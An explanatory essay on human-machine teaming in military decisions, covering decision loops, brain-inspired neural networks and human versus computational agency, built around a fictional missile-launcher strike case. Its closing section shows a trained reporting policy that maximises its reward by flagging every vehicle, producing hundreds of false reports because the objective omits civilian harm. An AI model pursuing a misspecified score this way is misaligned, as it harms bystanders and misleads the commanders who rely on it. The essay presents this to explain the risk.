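# Human-machine teaming in military decision-making: human agency and computational agency

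## What is human-machine teaming, and where is the tension said to lie?

In human-machine teaming, people and machines with artificial intelligence (AI) work interdependently on a shared task. In armed forces, the task may be patrolling, disposing of a bomb or deciding whether to attack. The machine may be an aircraft, a ground vehicle or software on a headquarters computer. British and American defence planners have included teaming in their plans because sensors collect more data than staffs can read and cheap drones now outnumber the people available to steer them. Another reason for teaming is that several forces, including those of Britain and Japan, struggle to recruit enough people.

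The dispute over human-machine teaming is about decisions that combine human agency with computational agency. Human agency is people's capacity to choose and act for reasons and to answer for their choices. Computational agency, which some authors call machine agency, is a computer system's capacity to select outputs or actions that serve an objective. In war, a decision that combines the two may be to kill someone. Critics doubt that the two kinds of agency fit together as easily as the word "team" suggests.

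### Definitions of a team

The main British text is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), or Joint Concept Note 1/18, which looks ahead to 2035 and is meant to guide the design of future forces. The Ministry describes human-machine teams as the "effective integration of humans, artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics into warfighting systems", with the purpose of outperforming an opponent, but gives no formal definition. It reasons that algorithms can search, count and classify large amounts of structured data without tiring, while people cope better with ambiguous contexts and unforeseen situations. Its leading example is a 2005 chess tournament, open to any mix of people and computers, in which two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters and stronger machines. Chess is a favourable example because its rules are fixed and both sides agree on who has won.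 The Ministry also restricts its analysis to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and concedes that its assumptions will no longer hold if machines come to match the human brain in every respect.

*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) defines teaming more exactly by separating it from collaboration. The paper came from a joint project of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation. Human-machine collaboration improves cognitive tasks, especially decision-making, whereas human-machine teaming carries out complex tasks in physical space through a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both the person and the machine. For example, when an operator sends a drone into defended airspace under set rules of engagement, the rules limit what the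 drone does, and the targets it classifies on its own change what the operator does next. Firing artillery is not teaming, because the gunner can predict what the gun will do and the gun produces no information of its own that the gunner must take into account. Full autonomy is not teaming either, because it removes the mutual dependence, although Kaushal and colleagues expect teaming to be a stepping stone towards it.

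Under a strict reading of this division, a commander who weighs a software report would be engaged in collaboration rather than teaming. Few other authors keep to the division, and the term "human-machine teaming" usually covers decisions as well as vehicles. The Ministry counts headquarters decisions among the uses of human-machine teams. *Decision-making* (Walker and Smeddle, 2024), a note for the Ministry's project on future command and control, refers to "human-machine teamed decision-makers".

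The British definition may be too wide. Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When?*, a study from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, point out that it covers a drone operator who uses image-recognition software to find a target, which is common in current wars and hardly a team. They also require two-way communication, tasks that pass back and forth as needed, shared awareness of the situation, and shared mental models, meaning compatible understandings of the task and of each other. They see a continuum between tool and teammate. Project Maven, an American programme that flags objects in surveillance footage, is near the tool end. The "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a crewed one, is further along but still short of a team.

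The official texts are unclear about whether machines count as team members. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) finds that British and American documents tend to presume a hierarchy in which people are in charge and machines are instruments that serve human goals. The word "team", however, suggests something closer to partnership.

### A launcher and two minutes

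A fictional case helps distinguish the terms. A commander is responsible for a stretch of front. Software that combines drone pictures with radio signals detects a vehicle half hidden beside a farm building and reports that it is a missile launcher. The commander has two minutes to decide whether to order a strike, because after that the vehicle may have fired or driven off. Soldiers may die if the report is right and the commander delays, but if the report is wrong, a strike may kill people in a farmer's lorry.

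The software in this case is a decision-support system, which gathers or analyses information or recommends actions, but leaves the formal decision to a person. Bode distinguishes descriptive, predictive and prescriptive uses of such systems. "This vehicle is a launcher" is a description. An estimate that the vehicle would fire within ten minutes would have been a prediction, and a recommendation to strike it with the nearest battery would have been a prescription.

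An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, can identify, track and attack a target without further human intervention. Some weapons, such as loitering munitions, are close to the boundary. These drones circle an area until they find something to strike. Their crews usually approve the attack, but Bode cites reports from Ukraine of munitions that complete the final stage without approval.

As early as 2018, the Ministry saw a difficulty with decision support, which can seem safer than the weapons that international debate began with. If AI filters information so that only one rational choice remains, the operator has merely the "illusion of a human made decision". The commander in the example may hold full formal authority over the strike, but has little left to decide if the screen shows the label "launcher" and omits that the radio signal came from the next field.

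### Loops and command

Writers on military AI describe the human role by its place in a decision loop. A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop can only supervise and veto, often within a time limit. When the human is out of the loop, which Bode also calls "off the loop", no person takes part once the system is running.

The three arrangements differ in what happens when the commander does nothing. If the commander is in the loop, two minutes of silence mean that no strike takes place. If the commander is on the loop, the strike goes ahead after the same silence. If the commander is out of the loop, the strike does not depend on a response. Bode warns that, in the first two arrangements, a person at the end of the process may provide only the appearance of control. The label gives that person's position but not what he or she knows or has time to check.

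The observe-orient-decide-act loop, or OODA loop, is a separate idea despite the similar name. American colonel John Boyd's model describes how a fighter, or a whole force, makes decisions. In the launcher case, the drone and the radio receiver *observe*. To *orient* is to work out what the observations mean by considering whether launchers have used this farm before, whether refugees are on the road, and what the enemy is likely to want. The commander then *decides* and the battery *acts*, and the result becomes a new observation. The side that completes the loop faster can act while its opponent is still trying to understand the situation, which is why speed is so important in plans for military AI.

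The Ministry's diagram of the loop labels the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test", so error is part of the model from the start. It also contains a path called "implicit guidance and control", by which orientation shapes action directly. Trained people often act this way, without a separate moment of choice.

The Ministry expects machines to dominate observation. It still wants humans to oversee fast machines that face similarly equipped opponents, partly to catch unplanned effects when automated systems interact and partly to step in when events exceed what the machines can handle. It acknowledges that stepping in may be hard, because automated systems tend to reach their limits at moments of high stress and may then hand the problem to a person who has not been following it and has no time to catch up.

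In mission command, the superior states the intent and subordinates choose how to fulfil it. An order to keep a bridge open until dusk leaves a subordinate free to strike the launcher, screen the bridge with smoke or divert the traffic. According to the Ministry, subordinates need enough independence to show initiative and keep up the tempo, while superiors need enough control to unify the effort and manage risk. When this approach is applied to AI, commanders raise or lower the level of automation as the context changes, and people still assess the risk.

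Mission command works because subordinates understand the purpose of an order and when to depart from its exact wording. The Ministry's glossary describes an autonomous system in nearly the same terms, as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Yet the Ministry states that it neither operates nor plans to develop lethal autonomous weapons, and that no machine in the era of narrow AI possesses ethical or legal autonomy. A machine that could take a subordinate's place in a lethal task would therefore belong to a class that the Ministry has ruled out. The campaign group Article 36, in *Shifting definitions* (2018), welcomed signs of flexibility about the definition. An annex to the concept note does treat autonomy as relative and dependent on context, although the glossary keeps the demanding wording.

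### Wiener's warning

The worry about such pairings is much older than the systems, going back at least to *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. The essay drew on checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. Wiener concluded that people may be able to understand a machine in principle, but only long after their criticism could have made a difference, because person and machine "operate on two distinct time scales".

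To stop a machine, an overseer needs a switch and enough information to know when to use it. Wiener compared an overseer without that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand because the body doesn't signal its position. In the launcher case, the commander's veto is of little use if nothing on the screen shows within two minutes that the label is wrong.

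Wiener warned about purpose as well as speed. He expected bad results wherever "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" pursue a common purpose that they have communicated incompletely. His military example was a learning machine that controls the launch of nuclear weapons. Its makers would have to train it on war games because they could not train it on real nuclear wars. If the games' scoring departed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a war the country did not survive. Wiener also saw a contradiction in wanting a servant that is both fully intelligent and fully obedient.

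Wiener's essay relies mostly on analogies and a few game-playing programs, so it offers hypotheses about military decisions more than evidence. Wiener also rejects the view that machines can only give back what people put into them. In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, the political theorist Schwarz takes the warning further, arguing that AI reduces the world to computable data in ways often foreign to human deliberation, and that people who work inside fast digital systems lose skill as moral agents. Schwarz's claim is stronger because slower machines or better displays might fix a mismatch of speed but would not obviously fix a difference in kind.

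### The argument in four steps

Put in order, these worries make an argument:

1. Teammates need shared aims, mutual predictability and answerability for what they do.
2. People supply these by acting on reasons, which they can state, share and dispute, and which others can hold against them afterwards.
3. Machines compute outputs from data and objectives.
4. Armed forces want machine speed and accountable human judgement in the same decision.

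If all of this is true, a military force that uses machines to speed up a decision loses the human judgement it meant to keep, and "team" is a misleading name for the result.

The requirements for teammates come from different sources. The definitions that Rickli and colleagues draw on centre on a common goal, interdependence and trust, and one of them allows a teammate to act on its own judgement within constraints that limit unpredictability. Answerability comes mainly from the military side, where the Ministry asks for "meaningful human accountability". Perhaps every member of a team must be answerable, or perhaps it is enough that at least one is. Deciding between these requires an account of what teams are for and studies of human-machine teams at work. A human-factors specialist whom Rickli and colleagues interviewed doubted that human teams are the right standard for machines.

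The claim that people act on reasons is less obvious when they have little time. A commander with two minutes to decide may follow drill, which Boyd's loop includes as implicit guidance, and find the reasons later. The claim therefore needs both a theory of what it means to act for a reason and evidence about how people decide under pressure.

The description of machines raises the opposite difficulty, since nobody disputes that they compute, but it is unclear whether computing an output excludes having a reason for it. Some scientists describe the brain as a computer too, and designers loosely based artificial neural networks, programs made of layers of simple numerical units, on the brain. The inner workings of brains and these networks are therefore relevant to the question. Bode objects to the contrast between humans and machines because people choose a system's design and label its data.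 On that view, agency is distributed, arising between people and machines.

Speed and judgement conflict only if more of one means less of the other. Experiments can test whether people with machines decide better than either does alone, and whether people can tell when to rely on a machine's output. Records of operations can show who made each decision and how long it took. Rules and system design might recover some of the lost time. The Ministry reports that in trials in 2016, operators could manage four or five uncrewed systems at once if none required concentrated attention, but when one did, attention to the others fell sharply. This suggests that operators have little attention to spare, and the Ministry expects future forces to have many more machines per person. A commander who has two minutes to examine one launcher report would have twenty seconds for each if six arrived in that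 time.

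## How far are AI systems modelled on the brain?

Some military texts describe AI as a copy of the human brain. In their 2024 note for the Ministry of Defence, Walker and Smeddle call deep learning, the training of artificial neural networks with many layers, "modelled on the human brain". They cite a 2019 article in the *New Statesman*, a political magazine. They add that these networks respond to inputs with "electrical output signals", which is true of nerve cells but misleading about software, whose units pass on numbers. One paragraph earlier, they state that current AI systems cannot understand as people do.

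The argument about teaming contrasts people, who act on reasons, with machines, which compute outputs. That contrast would be harder to draw if AI systems worked like brains. If they work quite differently, critics may conclude that machines have no judgement to contribute. Neither conclusion necessarily follows, and both depend on a claim about what engineers took from the brain.

### What engineers borrowed

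The modelling of AI on the brain began with *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts (1943). Because a nerve cell either fires or stays silent, they treated each firing as a statement that is true or false. A cell that fires only when two inputs arrive together computes "and". A cell that needs just one of them computes "or", and a connection that blocks firing supplies "not". McCulloch and Pitts proved that the behaviour of any net without loops can be written as an expression in this logic, and that a net can be built to match any such expression.

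They tried the method on an illusion in which a cold object feels warm if it touches the skin for a moment, but cold if it stays there. In their formulas, the "heat" cell fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and was silent two steps earlier. The "cold" cell fires if the cold receptor was active in both of the last two steps. From these formulas they drew a small net that would produce the illusion.

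The proofs required strong simplifications, including fixed thresholds and a net whose structure never changes. McCulloch and Pitts knew that real nervous systems learn, but they replaced a learning net with an equivalent fictitious one whose connections stay fixed. They warned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". The first artificial neurons were therefore an idealisation by their inventors' own account, and they lacked the ability to learn that is the main reason people use such networks today.

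In *The Perceptron* (1958), Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, described a "hypothetical nervous system, or machine" that could learn. It has three kinds of unit. Sensory points respond to light and connect at random to association units, each of which fires if its inputs reach a threshold. The association units drive response units, which stand for categories such as "square" or "circle". In the simplest version, an association unit gains strength whenever it is active, so the same picture tends to produce the same response again.

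The US Navy paid for much of this work. Rosenblatt's paper acknowledges a contract with the Office of Naval Research, and the same contract number appears on the title page of the *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960), written for the machine his laboratory built. The Mark I had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units, and electric motors turned the dials that held its weights. Rosenblatt's *Final Summary Report* (1971), for a later contract, still names the Office as sponsor. Military target recognition was also an early prospect. Rosenblatt listed types of aircraft among the patterns a perceptron could tell apart, and in the early 1960s the photographic division of the Central Intelligence Agency studied the Mark I for finding planes and ships in aerial pictures.

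Rosenblatt made larger claims for his machine's likeness to the brain than McCulloch and Pitts had for theirs. His 1958 article in the laboratory's magazine, *Research Trends*, presents the perceptron under a line promising a machine that "responds like the human mind". He is more careful in the article itself, where he sets a diagram of the brain beside one of the perceptron and then lists differences. For example, the perceptron can do without the brain's orderly map of the visual field. He also concedes that nobody had demonstrated a biological counterpart to the perceptron's memory trace, the gain in strength on which all its learning depended.

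Rosenblatt predicted that, after being shown 100 squares and 100 circles, a small perceptron with 100 association units for each response would identify a figure it had already seen with probability 0.92 and a new one with probability 0.85. He reported that simulations on an IBM computer supported the main predictions. But an experimenter had to force the right responses during training. Otherwise, a perceptron of this type drifted towards giving the same response to everything.

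A later borrowing came from the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. Around 1960, the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at one angle in one place, and others to the same edge anywhere within a wider area. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with layers modelled on both kinds of cell, and by 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a related design to read handwritten digits. These convolutional networks apply one small grid of weights at every position in an image, so the same edge detector works everywhere. The layers that search for edges and shapes are modelled on the brain, but the shared weights are not, because each cell in the cortex has its own connections. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage is often based on this design.

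### One artificial neuron

A single unit is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose that one unit in the launcher software has three inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the vehicle has a long body, whether a radio signal comes from its exact position, and whether it is parked beside a building. The vehicle at the farm has a long body and stands by a barn, while the signal comes from the next field. Its inputs are 1, 0 and 1. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, here 0.6, 0.4 and −0.3, and adds a constant called the bias, here −0.1:

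(1 × 0.6) + (0 × 0.4) + (1 × −0.3) − 0.1 = 0.2

Most networks then pass the sum through another function. A common one turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, so the output here stays at 0.2.

Training changes the weights. Suppose that an analyst later establishes that the vehicle was a launcher and labels the example 1. The output was 0.8 too low. A usual measure of error is half the square of the gap, which gives ½ × 0.8² = 0.32. Calculus shows how the error responds to each weight: raising a weight slightly reduces the error at a rate of 0.8 times that weight's input. The training program multiplies this rate by a small number, the learning rate, and adds the result to the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight whose input was 1 rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.08, and a weight whose input was 0 stays the same. The bias also rises by 0.08. The new weights are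 0.68, 0.4 and −0.22, the new bias is −0.02, and the unit now gives

(1 × 0.68) + (0 × 0.4) + (1 × −0.22) − 0.02 = 0.44

The error has fallen from 0.32 to about 0.16. This one example also raised the weight for nearby buildings from −0.3 to −0.22, only because that input happened to be 1, so the unit is now more likely to classify a vehicle beside a building as a launcher. A short vehicle with no radio signal next to a barn would have scored −0.4 before the step and now scores −0.24. Training on many labelled pictures of farm lorries would lower the weight again, but someone would have to collect them.

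### Backpropagation and attention

The calculation above works for a unit whose correct output is known. In a network with many layers, the training data don't give correct outputs for the units in the middle, so the program has to work out how much each one contributed to the final error. Specialists call this the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986 through work by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, solves it by working backwards through the network from the final error.

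Suppose the launcher unit feeds a final unit through a connection with a weight of 0.5, and the final output is 0.8 too low. A small rise in the launcher unit's output raises the final output by half as much, so the launcher unit's share of the error is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The program uses 0.4 to adjust that unit's weights, then passes shares of it to the layer before, and so on back to the input. For this, the program needs the exact strength of every connection along the way and a stored record of what each unit did on the forward pass. A computer can easily meet these requirements, but critics soon pointed out that it is hard to imagine how a brain could.

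Language models add a step, called attention, for which there was no known biological model. They use a design called the transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers, from which it derives three more lists called a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with the keys of others, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values.

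A transformer might process the report "the lorry left the barn because it was on fire". If the query for "it" scores 2 against the key for "lorry" and 0 against the key for "barn", and we ignore the other words, the standard formula gives weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The updated numbers for "it" then consist mostly of the value for "lorry". The name "attention" comes from psychology, but the design came from work on machine translation and suited chips that carry out many multiplications at once. A person hears words one after another and soon forgets most of the exact wording, whereas a transformer keeps numbers for every earlier word within its length limit and can compare each new word with all of them.

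### How biological neurons differ

Neurons send electrical pulses whose timing can matter, and chemicals in the surrounding tissue alter how the neurons respond. Neurons also work without a common clock. Training a network by backpropagation alternates between a forward pass and a backward pass, which requires global coordination. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) contrasts this coordination with the asynchronous, continuous activity of the cortex.

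Artificial neurons are also much simpler than biological ones. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, trained artificial networks to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed computer simulation of one large cortical neuron, given the same inputs. They needed a network of five to eight layers to match the simulated cell's output to the millisecond. When they removed one type of receptor from the cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. The brain may not use all of this complexity, but the simulation suggests that it takes a whole artificial network to reproduce what one biological neuron does. The single unit in the launcher example therefore corresponds to very little of a biological neuron.

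The two kinds of network also learn from very different amounts of data. A child hears at most about 100 million words before the teenage years, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), more than a hundred thousand times as many. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a child also learns from sight, touch and movement and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. The brain also uses less power. It runs on about 20 watts, while one high-end AI processor of the type that was standard in 2024 can draw 700 watts, and large models need several, although one such machine can serve many users at once.

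A brain belongs to a body that gets tired, feels fear and can die. The commander at the farm learned about danger partly by being in danger. A drone has sensors and motors, but engineers usually train its image software elsewhere on stored pictures, and nothing happens to the software if it gives the wrong label. How much this difference matters for judgement depends on what judgement is. Fear and fatigue can make a commander's decisions worse as well as better.

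### Do brains learn by backpropagation?

The dispute about learning is the most technical part of the comparison, and the part that new evidence has changed most. Francis Crick, who had turned to neuroscience after his work on the structure of DNA, was an influential early sceptic. In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), he granted that the new algorithms had seemed to promise a fresh approach to the brain, but judged that most of the networks "are unrealistic in important respects". In an undated interview, however, he called computing with many simple units in parallel "more brain-like" than the way an ordinary personal computer works, while stressing that nobody could yet know which approach would prove useful.

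Recent reviews still find classical backpropagation implausible as an account of the brain. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) takes three objections from earlier work by Whittington and Bogacz. First, a synapse, the junction between two neurons, seems to have access only to nearby signals, while backpropagation adjusts each weight using an error computed elsewhere in the network. Second, the backward pass uses the same weights as the forward pass, as in the multiplication by 0.5 above, and there is no obvious way for a separate set of nerve fibres to copy those strengths. Third, backpropagation needs outputs that change smoothly, but a neuron either spikes or does not.

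Neuroscientists and engineers have therefore looked for learning rules that a brain could follow. One family relies on neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that affect many cells at once. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) suggests that these chemicals, together with feedback signals, could tell synapses what to change. *Diffusion of Neuromodulators for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2026) examines a version in which the signal spreads through the network and each connection responds to the local concentration, so no wire has to reach it. This version is meant to address a weakness in e-prop, one of the more successful substitutes for backpropagation, which performs worse when feedback connections are as sparse as they are in real brains. So far, according to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, no alternative equals backpropagation in scale, generality and fit with existing hardware. Engineers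 therefore have good reason to keep using backpropagation, even though the brain probably does not use it in that form.

In *Backpropagation and the brain*, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) accept that the cortex could hardly carry out backpropagation in its strict form, but argue that it may do something with a similar effect. The cortex has many feedback connections. If feedback changes a neuron's activity, that change could serve as a local error signal, and its synapses would not need an exact copy of distant weights.

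Part of this idea now has experimental support. In February 2026, a team under Mark Harnett at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported in *Nature* that neurons in mice receive individual teaching signals. According to the abstract of their paper, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites*, the team linked two intermingled groups of four or five neurons each in a mouse's cortex to a striped pattern on a computer display. The mouse had to change the activity of both groups to rotate the pattern towards a target angle. Because the team had set the rule linking the neurons to the pattern, they knew which changes would help. They recorded from the cell bodies and from the distant branches, called dendrites, where they expected teaching signals to arrive.

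This result weakens the old objection that brains have nothing like a tailored error signal, but it does not show that they use backpropagation. The abstract lists individual teaching signals as a feature of several learning methods, including backpropagation and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The result also comes from a handful of neurons in mice learning to turn a pattern, an artificial task very different from learning military command.

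### Networks that predict brain activity

Other studies set aside learning and compare how trained networks and brains respond to the same picture or sentence. Yamins and colleagues (2014) found that networks trained to recognise objects could predict how neurons in a high-level visual area of macaque monkeys responded to images, although the networks had not been trained on brain data. Networks that recognised objects better also tended to predict the neural responses better. Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) obtained similar results for language, where transformers best predicted human brain responses to sentences.

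These studies suggest that training for a task can push a network towards some of the representations that a brain uses. Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, object that a network can predict brain activity well without sharing the brain's mechanism. In ordinary photographs, many properties vary together. If animals with fur also tend to have a certain outline, a network that responds to the fur can predict a neuron that responds to the outline. To separate the two, experimenters have to vary one property while holding the other fixed. On many such tests from psychology, the networks do not behave like people. For example, they often rely on texture where people rely on shape.

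Researchers who build such models have given similar warnings. In 2022, Ila Fiete of MIT advised great care in deciding whether a model makes a real prediction about the brain, in remarks reposted in Slashdot's *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain*. Her co-author Mikail Khona said that models can arrive at a brain-like solution if researchers impose the correct constraints. When they do, some of the likeness comes from the researchers' choices.

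In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described structure inside language models that resembles the workspace in global workspace theory. This psychological theory proposes that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes at once, and that being conscious of something consists in this. The resemblance concerns how information flows, so it could hold between systems made of very different parts. It would not by itself show that a model is conscious, because the theory may be false or the resemblance may not extend to the features that the theory says are essential.

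### Brain-like hardware for armed forces

Because present systems borrow so little from the brain, a military force might ask for machines that borrow more. Neuromorphic chips imitate features of nerve tissue. Typically, their units send pulses only when they have something to signal, and memory sits next to the circuits that use it. The chips' practical advantage is that they use little power, which matters a great deal in a small drone. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped to pay for IBM's TrueNorth chip, which in 2014 had a million such units and consumed about 70 milliwatts. TrueNorth's signalling was brain-like, but its networks did not learn as a brain does. Engineers trained them on other computers and then loaded them onto the chip.

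James Giordano, who directs a centre on future warfare at the US National Defense University, expects the approach to do more than save energy. In *Beyond Mechanistic Control*, Giordano (2025) argues that current military AI follows fixed chains, in which input A leads to process B and output C, and may fail badly in unfamiliar situations. He proposes systems that weigh many criteria before acting, change with experience, and interpret data in context. An uncrewed vehicle of this kind would combine images, intercepted messages, patterns of behaviour and the aims of the mission before attacking a target. He claims that this would bring more flexibility and fewer false alarms.

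The essay offers no test or working system to support these gains, and it overstates the contrast with existing AI. Giordano describes the first feature in terms of weights and thresholds that determine whether the inputs meet the criteria for action. Rosenblatt's perceptron already worked this way, and so does the unit in the launcher example. Ordinary software can also combine pictures with radio signals.

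A more substantial difference is that the brain changes through experience, while most networks in use have fixed weights once training ends. A launcher detector that kept learning in the field could adapt when the enemy changed its camouflage, but it could also label the same vehicle a lorry one day and a launcher a few days later, without anyone having approved the change. Giordano warns that a check at one point in time may not predict later behaviour, and that the system's accumulated "institutional memory" may be hard to audit, modify or reset. He therefore recommends starting with intelligence analysis and decision support, where people keep the final authority, and widening the machines' autonomy only as experience and oversight improve. By his account, a closer likeness to the brain makes a machine harder to control. Commanders accept similar unpredictability in subordinates, but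 they can question subordinates and hold them responsible.

### From structure to judgement

Even if engineers built a machine with spiking units, local learning and teaching signals for each cell, it would not necessarily have good judgement, or any. A mouse's cortex has all of these features, if the MIT results hold, yet a mouse cannot judge whether to fire on a farm. One could reply that the human brain is larger and differently organised, and that people also grow up among others who teach them. That is a fair reply, but it means the relevant likeness lies in organisation and upbringing rather than in neurons, and the phrase "modelled on the human brain" gives no information about either.

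It is also unsafe to infer that a machine cannot exercise judgement because its wiring differs from the brain's. McCulloch and Pitts showed that an indefinite number of differently connected nets can realise the same logical expression. If judgement means producing the right responses to situations, a machine with quite different wiring might produce them too. However, their proof covers only idealised nets and logical functions, and critics of teaming dispute that judgement is such a function.

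One reply is that understanding needs more than correct responses. Walker and Smeddle cite Robert Pepperrell, who argues that a machine could understand naturally only if it were conscious, and that it might become conscious if it implemented the kinds of biological processes and structures that human understanding depends on. On this view, the differences between brains and present machines are a reason to doubt that these machines understand, but better engineering could in principle remove them. The view assumes that understanding requires consciousness, and someone could accept every listed difference without accepting that assumption.

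In a foreword to *Human, Machine, War* (edited by Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, 2025), the historian Lawrence Freedman writes that machines "can tell you how to fight wars but not why". This doubt about machine judgement concerns political purposes and people's reasons for them, so it would apply equally to a machine with perfectly realistic neurons that had no part in those purposes.

The comparison is more useful for thinking about mistakes. Walker and Smeddle warn that an enemy can alter an input so that a network mistakes a weapon for a harmless object. The alteration might not deceive a person, and the reliance on texture that Bowers and colleagues describe could cause other errors that people would not make. A network may fail to recognise a large vehicle in plain view because of a pattern painted on its roof. A commander who has heard that the software works like a brain may instead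 expect it to miss small or half-hidden vehicles, as a tired analyst would.

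## How does human agency differ from computational agency?

The contrast between people and machines has to rest on what each does in reaching a decision, because a network's structure doesn't settle whether it can judge. Philosophers developed the term "agent" to explain how what people do differs from what merely happens to them, while computer scientists developed it as a general description of programs that act on their surroundings.

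### Acting for reasons

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if the question "Why are you doing that?" can be answered with a reason for acting. In her best-known example, a man pumps poisoned water into the tank of a house. His single action can be described as moving his arm, working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the people in the house, and each description answers the question "why?" about the one before. If the pump also clicks in a rhythm that he hasn't noticed, he isn't beating out that rhythm intentionally, because if asked why he was doing it, he could only reply that he didn't know he was.

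Suppose the commander at the farm orders the strike and the vehicle turns out to be a lorry. With that one order, the commander intentionally struck a vehicle and unintentionally killed a farmer. Which of these the commander did intentionally depends partly on what the screen showed.

Donald Davidson, in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), added that a reason must cause the action. A reason combines a wish, or some other attitude in favour of an outcome, with a belief about how to bring it about. The commander might want to protect the soldiers and believe the software's report, and might also want revenge for a friend whom a launcher killed last week. Either reason would make sense of the order, but the commander acted on whichever one caused it, and might be wrong about which that was. Davidson later found a gap in this account. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging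 on his rope and believes that letting go would achieve this. The thought shakes him so badly that he lets go by accident. His wish and belief caused the fall, but he did not drop the man on purpose. A wish and a belief must therefore cause an action in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is.

Michael Bratman was more interested in why people settle matters in advance. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he starts from the fact that people have little time to think and that others need to know what to expect of them. A plan helps with both. It rules out options that conflict with it, leaves details open until later, and stays in force unless something new gives a reason to reconsider. The commander may have resolved at dawn to fire near farms only if two independent sources agreed. At noon, two minutes are enough to check whether the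 drone and the radio receiver agree, but not to work out the rule. The superior's intent in mission command is also a plan of this kind, left incomplete on purpose. From the late 1980s, Bratman and several AI researchers applied his theory to software. They designed programs with separate stores of beliefs, desires and intentions, in which an intention, once adopted, limits which options the program evaluates next.

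The anthropologist Laura Ahearn, whose definition Bode adopts, describes agency as "the socioculturally mediated capacity to act". Rank, training, rules of engagement and the likely punishment for a mistake all affect what a commander can do. Bode combines this definition with Mireille Hildebrandt's view that agents use a capacity to reason when they make choices. If a person's options depend partly on their setting, software that becomes part of that setting can change human agency as well as assist it.

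*Who Holds the Reins?*, an opinion piece from Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI), argues that people own a decision only if the reasoning behind it is theirs. By that standard, the Ministry of Defence's worry about filtered options would apply even where several options remain. The standard may be too demanding, because commanders have always relied on reasoning by scouts and staff officers that they could not have reproduced. "My intelligence officer was sure" is a reason, though sometimes a poor one. A more modest standard would require the commander to be able to explain why that source deserved belief.

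None of these accounts requires a person to deliberate before acting, and people under pressure often don't. In the 1980s, Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about 156 decisions at fires. In about four out of five, the commander recognised the type of situation and took the first workable course without comparing it with others. Such a commander can still answer Anscombe's question afterwards, but the answer may be false. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers to choose the best. Shoppers favoured the pair on the far right and said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. A commander's explanation of a strike is therefore fallible evidence of what caused the order.

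### From an objective to an action

Computational agency is easier to define because engineers have to write it out. For example, a version of the launcher software that decides for itself whether to report a vehicle needs an objective. Engineers usually express this as a reward, a number that rates each outcome. They might award 1 point for each launcher reported, deduct 0.05 for each false alarm, and give 0 for silence. The penalty is small because they worry most about missed launchers.

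The software also needs a policy, a rule that assigns every situation an action or a probability for each action. In most modern systems, the policy is an artificial neural network. The network takes in pictures and signals and outputs probabilities for "report" and "stay silent".

Training changes the policy so that its expected reward rises. The expected reward is the average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If one in ten vehicles that look like the one at the farm is a launcher, reporting such a vehicle earns on average

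(0.1 × 1) − (0.9 × 0.05) = 0.055

and silence earns nothing. A policy that reports half of these vehicles has an expected reward of 0.0275 for each vehicle it sees. Reporting 60% of them raises this to 0.033, and reporting all of them to 0.055. Nobody has to calculate this in advance. The training program tries both actions many times and adjusts the network's weights to make the better-scoring action more likely.

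By its own measure, the trained system does very well. Out of 1,000 such vehicles, it reports all 100 launchers and scores 55 points. It also sends the commander 900 reports about lorries. The commander wanted to protect soldiers without killing farmers, and nothing in the score stands for the farmers. Suppose the commander strikes whatever the system reports, and thinks that destroying one lorry is four times as bad as destroying one launcher is good. By those values, each report is worth

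(0.1 × 1) − (0.9 × 4) = −3.5

and the system should stay silent about any vehicle that is less than 80% likely to be a launcher. Under the engineers' numbers, the cut-off is just below 5%.

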